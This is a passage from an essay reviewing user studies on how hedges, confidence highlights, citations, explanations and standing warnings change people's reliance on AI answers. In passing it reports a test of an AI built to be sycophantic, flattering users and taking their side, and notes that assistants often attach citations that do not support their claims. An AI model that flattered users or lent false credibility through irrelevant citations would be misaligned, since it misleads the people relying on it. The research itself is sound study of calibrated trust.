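A different problem with the red shading is that some of it probably marked nothing worth checking, because a word may be improbable only because of how the sentence is phrased. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it "visual noise". Participants may also have assumed that an answer with little red in it had been checked. The experiment compared many outcomes, so the rise in agreement needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it.

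Explaining an AI's uncertainty in words seems to make little difference to how often people agree with it. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), people agreed with the AI on about 52% of claims when it explained its uncertainty, 55% when it gave no explanation and 58% when it explained its verdict. The three groups reported similar trust.

### "I'm not sure, but ..."

Villavicencio and colleagues took much of their design from a 2023 experiment that had a more encouraging result. In it, 404 people answered eight medical questions, most of them with help from an invented search assistant that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the assistant's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

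| Group | Final answers correct |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 74.2% |
| Assistant with "I'm not sure, but ..." | 72.8% |
| Assistant with "There is uncertainty, but ..." | 67.9% |
| Assistant without hedges | 63.9% |

The personal hedge recovered most of what people had lost by using a bad assistant. The gain from the impersonal hedge was not statistically significant.

However, the researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong (an AUROC of 0.5 for detecting errors). They could still help, because almost anything that makes people doubt an assistant is useful when the assistant is wrong half the time.

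A rough calculation shows how this would change with a better assistant. In the group that saw the personal hedge, accuracy was 3.0 points lower on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the assistant was right, and 8.4 points higher when it was wrong. That averages to a gain of 2.7 points if half the answers are wrong, but a loss of 1.9 points if one in ten is wrong. The effect is zero when about 26% of answers are wrong. Current assistants have a much lower error rate than that on many everyday questions, so hedges help only if they fall on the claims that are more likely to be wrong.

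The exact words matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that opened with different phrases.

| Opening of the answer | Relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
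| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published figures are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" are 32 points apart, though few writers would expect them to differ.

"I'm not sure" was also the most common hedge the study found in chat models' output. People almost entirely stop relying on an answer that comes with this phrase. That is fine for the minister's name, which takes a minute to look up. But if a claim is hard to check and 80% likely to be right, the phrase makes people discard a good answer.

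### The same hedge in another language

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether hedges work the same way outside English. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese and gave them hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

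People relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied even more on openings that expressed no degree of certainty, such as "The answer is". Readers therefore treat an unlabelled answer as reliable, whereas a chart has a category for areas that nobody has assessed.

Japanese speakers hedge more than English speakers, and GPT-4o followed this norm when researchers prompted it to express its certainty. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty were weak. But the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, since a hedge is a less reliable sign of doubt where everyone hedges out of politeness.

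Rathi and colleagues then multiplied how often people relied on strongly worded answers by how often such answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the result was 7.5% in English (66.3% × 11.3%) and 11.7% in Japanese (78.9% × 14.9%). This is only an estimate, because the two rates come from different questions and nobody in the experiment saw a wrong answer. Still, a developer who tuned the wording of labels on English speakers would probably make it too strong or too weak for speakers of other languages.

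### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Assistants usually follow an answer with reasons, and many add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how reasons and links affect people who don't know the answer. The researchers gave 308 people eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers attributed to an invented model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer had an explanation and whether it had three links to real, relevant pages.

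The first two columns of figures in the table show how often participants were right. The last two show their overall accuracy with assistants of different quality, calculated from the first two.

| Answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong | Overall, if the AI is right half the time | Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
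| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept the answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which is what a label should do. Sources alone work best for an assistant that is right half the time, but giving both is better for one that is right 90% of the time, even though people then accept more of its errors. This assumes that people would react the same way to a more accurate assistant, and they might trust it more.

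Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations had a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The contradictions had arisen naturally and affected only three questions, so the questions may explain part of the difference. But the result suggests that software could help readers by pointing out where an answer contradicts itself, because this gives them a reason for doubt that they can judge themselves, which a percentage does not.

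Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened one in all four tasks that had links. People were right 60.1% of the time when they opened a source and 49.2% when they didn't. They also took about a minute longer when they opened one (2.11 minutes instead of 1.08). If opening sources caused the whole difference in accuracy, each additional right answer would take about nine and a half minutes of extra time (1.03 ÷ 0.109), so checking would be worthwhile for anyone who valued a right answer more than that time. The true benefit may be smaller, since people who open sources may be more careful anyway.

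The participants had no such reason to check. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75 whether or not their answers were right, and checking took a minute, so skipping the sources was sensible under the rule. In a smaller study by the same researchers, people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to an observer, and they opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the main experiment. Rates of checking in paid online studies may therefore reflect the setting as much as the label.

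### Citations that lend credit without support

The sources in that experiment were sound, but many of the citations that assistants give don't support the claims they're attached to. A reader who doesn't open those citations gets the impression that the claims are supported.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links to the top results of a web search for the answer, while others saw random links from somebody else's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones, but Ding and colleagues report that people still trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none.

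Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. The researchers counted hovering over a citation number as a check, since that displayed the link's address, so the figure overstates how often participants read a source. Participants also gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but the experiment can't show whether doubt led them to check or resulted from checking.

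Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showing AI search results on nine public issues to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. In the chatbot experiment, people could tell from the address that a random link was about an unrelated subject, but an invented reference on the right subject gives no such clue.

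The same experiment tested coloured highlights for confidence. Some participants saw low-confidence passages in orange, and others also saw high-confidence passages in green. Both versions reduced trust, though the one with green reduced it less. Li and Aral conclude that showing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite establish this, because nobody saw green alone and the orange may have caused the entire drop in trust.

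People who saw highlights trusted the AI answer less, but they also clicked on fewer results and spent less time on them than people who saw the plain answer. People who saw references clicked on more results and spent longer on them. The highlights may have led people to dismiss the answer instead of examining it. The experiment can't show whether dismissing it was a mistake, because it asked questions with no agreed answer, such as whether gun control reduces crime.

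Showing the supporting passage beside the claim would save readers from opening another page. The user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares this with showing the full source or an AI's explanation, and notes that there is little evidence on how people use such aids when judging an answer.

### Warnings that are always there

Most assistants display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices of a similar form on 2,610 people. The AI was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and take their side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout. One version said only that this was an AI, the second added that it was sycophantic, and the third also described how this could affect the user.

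The basic banner changed none of the perceptions the researchers measured. The two stronger banners made the AI seem less objective, and the strongest also lowered ratings of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations, slightly below the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. None of the banners much changed how far people followed the AI's advice.

The result applies only in part here, because the warning was about flattery rather than facts. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier study in which disclaimers about a model's limits did reduce excessive trust. But in their own study, many participants who saw no marks checked answers anyway because they already knew from experience that AI makes mistakes, so a permanent notice has little to add.

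Other parts of a conversation can also make a label less effective. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people then spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones that broke a stated requirement. They accepted such errors more often when the assistant had asked about the topic involved.

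People whom the assistant had asked questions did not trust it more in general than people it had asked nothing, so a survey of trust would have missed the effect. Self-reports of checking are no more reliable, because 143 of the 180 people said they always or often compare options and check details when they work with AI.

Few people notice a factual error even when they have the source. In a pilot test with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues planted one recommendation that broke a requirement and one that contradicted the attached source. Six people noticed the first and one noticed the second. Nothing in the answers marked where the errors were, as a claim-by-claim label would.

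### What people do in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, people ask their own questions and live with the consequences of any errors. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines two large collections of conversations that users had published or agreed to share, with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. In 368,644 cases, the user replied to something that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into accepting, checking (such as "What is your source?") and challenging (such as "The notice says Monday").

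Users checked or challenged the assistant in 28.7% of these cases. That is more than one might expect from the laboratory results, but it measures something different. Asking an assistant whether it is sure isn't an independent check, because the model that made the claim also answers the question. And users who looked the answer up elsewhere without telling the assistant were counted as accepting its claim.

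Hedges made little visible difference. Relative to accepting an answer, users were 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to challenge it when its wording was uncertain. For example, if 15 users checked an unhedged answer for every 70 who accepted it, 16 or 17 would check a hedged one for every 70 who accepted it. The hedge may not have caused even this difference, because a difficult question can lead to both a hedged answer and a doubtful user.

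The association depended on the task. In technical help, hedged answers were associated with slightly more checking by users but 14% less challenging, again relative to accepting. A programmer who reads "this may be a driver problem" has something to try next and less reason to object. The topic, the purpose of the request and the point in the conversation together predicted the user's reply better than the features of the answer did, although neither set predicted it well (AUROC 0.59 and 0.55).

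Scrutiny was also concentrated in a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the top tenth had a check or challenge in more than 70% of those exchanges. Biswas and Lin found that most of the tendency for one challenge to follow another came from differences between conversations rather than the order of turns. Doubt therefore seems to depend partly on the user or task.

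Many users had little to check in any case. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The detector for such appeals made many false matches, but even after correcting for them, Biswas and Lin estimate that appeals to authority outnumbered addresses by between 10 and 20 to one. The records may also have lost some links. The conversations end in 2025, and assistants that routinely search the web may now give more links.

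### Nobody seems to have tested a date

These labels all express uncertainty, point to a source or give a general warning. None gives the date of the knowledge behind a claim. There seems to be no published experiment on dated labels, at least among research preprints, so we don't know whether people would act on one such as "as of June 2025".

A date may work differently. Unlike a bare 49%, it suggests a specific check, such as looking for news since June 2025. It also doesn't describe the model's reliability, so it might not lower trust in the whole answer the way orange highlights did.

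Someone who doesn't know how often Portugal replaces its ministers may take "as of June 2025" to mean the information is recent enough to trust. Many mariners didn't understand the purpose of a dated mark on their charts, and small language models made little use of dates until they were also told when a recommendation had expired. A phrase such as "may have changed since June 2025" would make the warning more explicit.

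A simple experiment could give everyone the same answer about Lisbon with either no label, a percentage, a date, or a date and a note on how often the fact changes. A label would succeed if people looked up the minister but not the capital. Whether people agreed with the answer would be a poor measure, because an outdated answer can look as plausible as a current one.

### Did the labels fail, or were they bad labels?

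The pessimistic case is that people don't follow up on labels. Most don't open cited sources, and citations raise trust even when they are worthless. The most fine-grained marks increased agreement with wrong answers as much as with right ones. In the 2023 experiment, people without AI did at least as well as those whose assistant hedged. Warnings that were always displayed changed people's opinions more than their behaviour.

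One argument in favour of labels is that researchers have mostly tested poor ones, in conditions where no label could work. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's scores uncalibrated, to match what current systems would show, and participants noticed that the certainty often didn't match the quality of the answer. The 2023 experiment used randomly placed hedges. The medical questions were hard to settle even with a search. Participants saw each label for less than half an hour, which is too short to learn how far to trust a given percentage or colour, and they usually had nothing to lose by being wrong.

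A simple product helps to separate the two explanations. The number of errors that people correct by checking is

wrong claims that the label marks × share of these that people check × share of checks that succeed.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people opened a source about 26% of the time, and 37% of those who opened one for a wrong answer ended up right. At these rates, even if a perfect label marked all 20 wrong claims in a set of 100, people would correct only about two of them (20 × 0.26 × 0.37).

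But the 26% comes from answers without any label, so a mark that people had learned to trust might raise it. The 37% comes from questions chosen for their difficulty, while almost every search for a minister's name succeeds. If people checked 80% of the marked claims and 95% of those checks succeeded, they would correct 15 of the 20.

The defence seems stronger for stale facts than for medical questions, because checking whether a fact is stale is quick and usually decisive. But it is not a full answer to the pessimists. Mariners are trained, their labels come from official surveys and their ships are at risk, yet most of those who answered the questionnaire didn't use the label display on their electronic charts.

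A developer can have the assistant do the check instead of the reader. A search is far less of a burden for an assistant than a minute's work is for a person, so under the rule, the assistant looks up the minister before it answers. The label would then be kept for claims such as the birthday, where the search has found nothing better and the reader has to decide whether to use the date.
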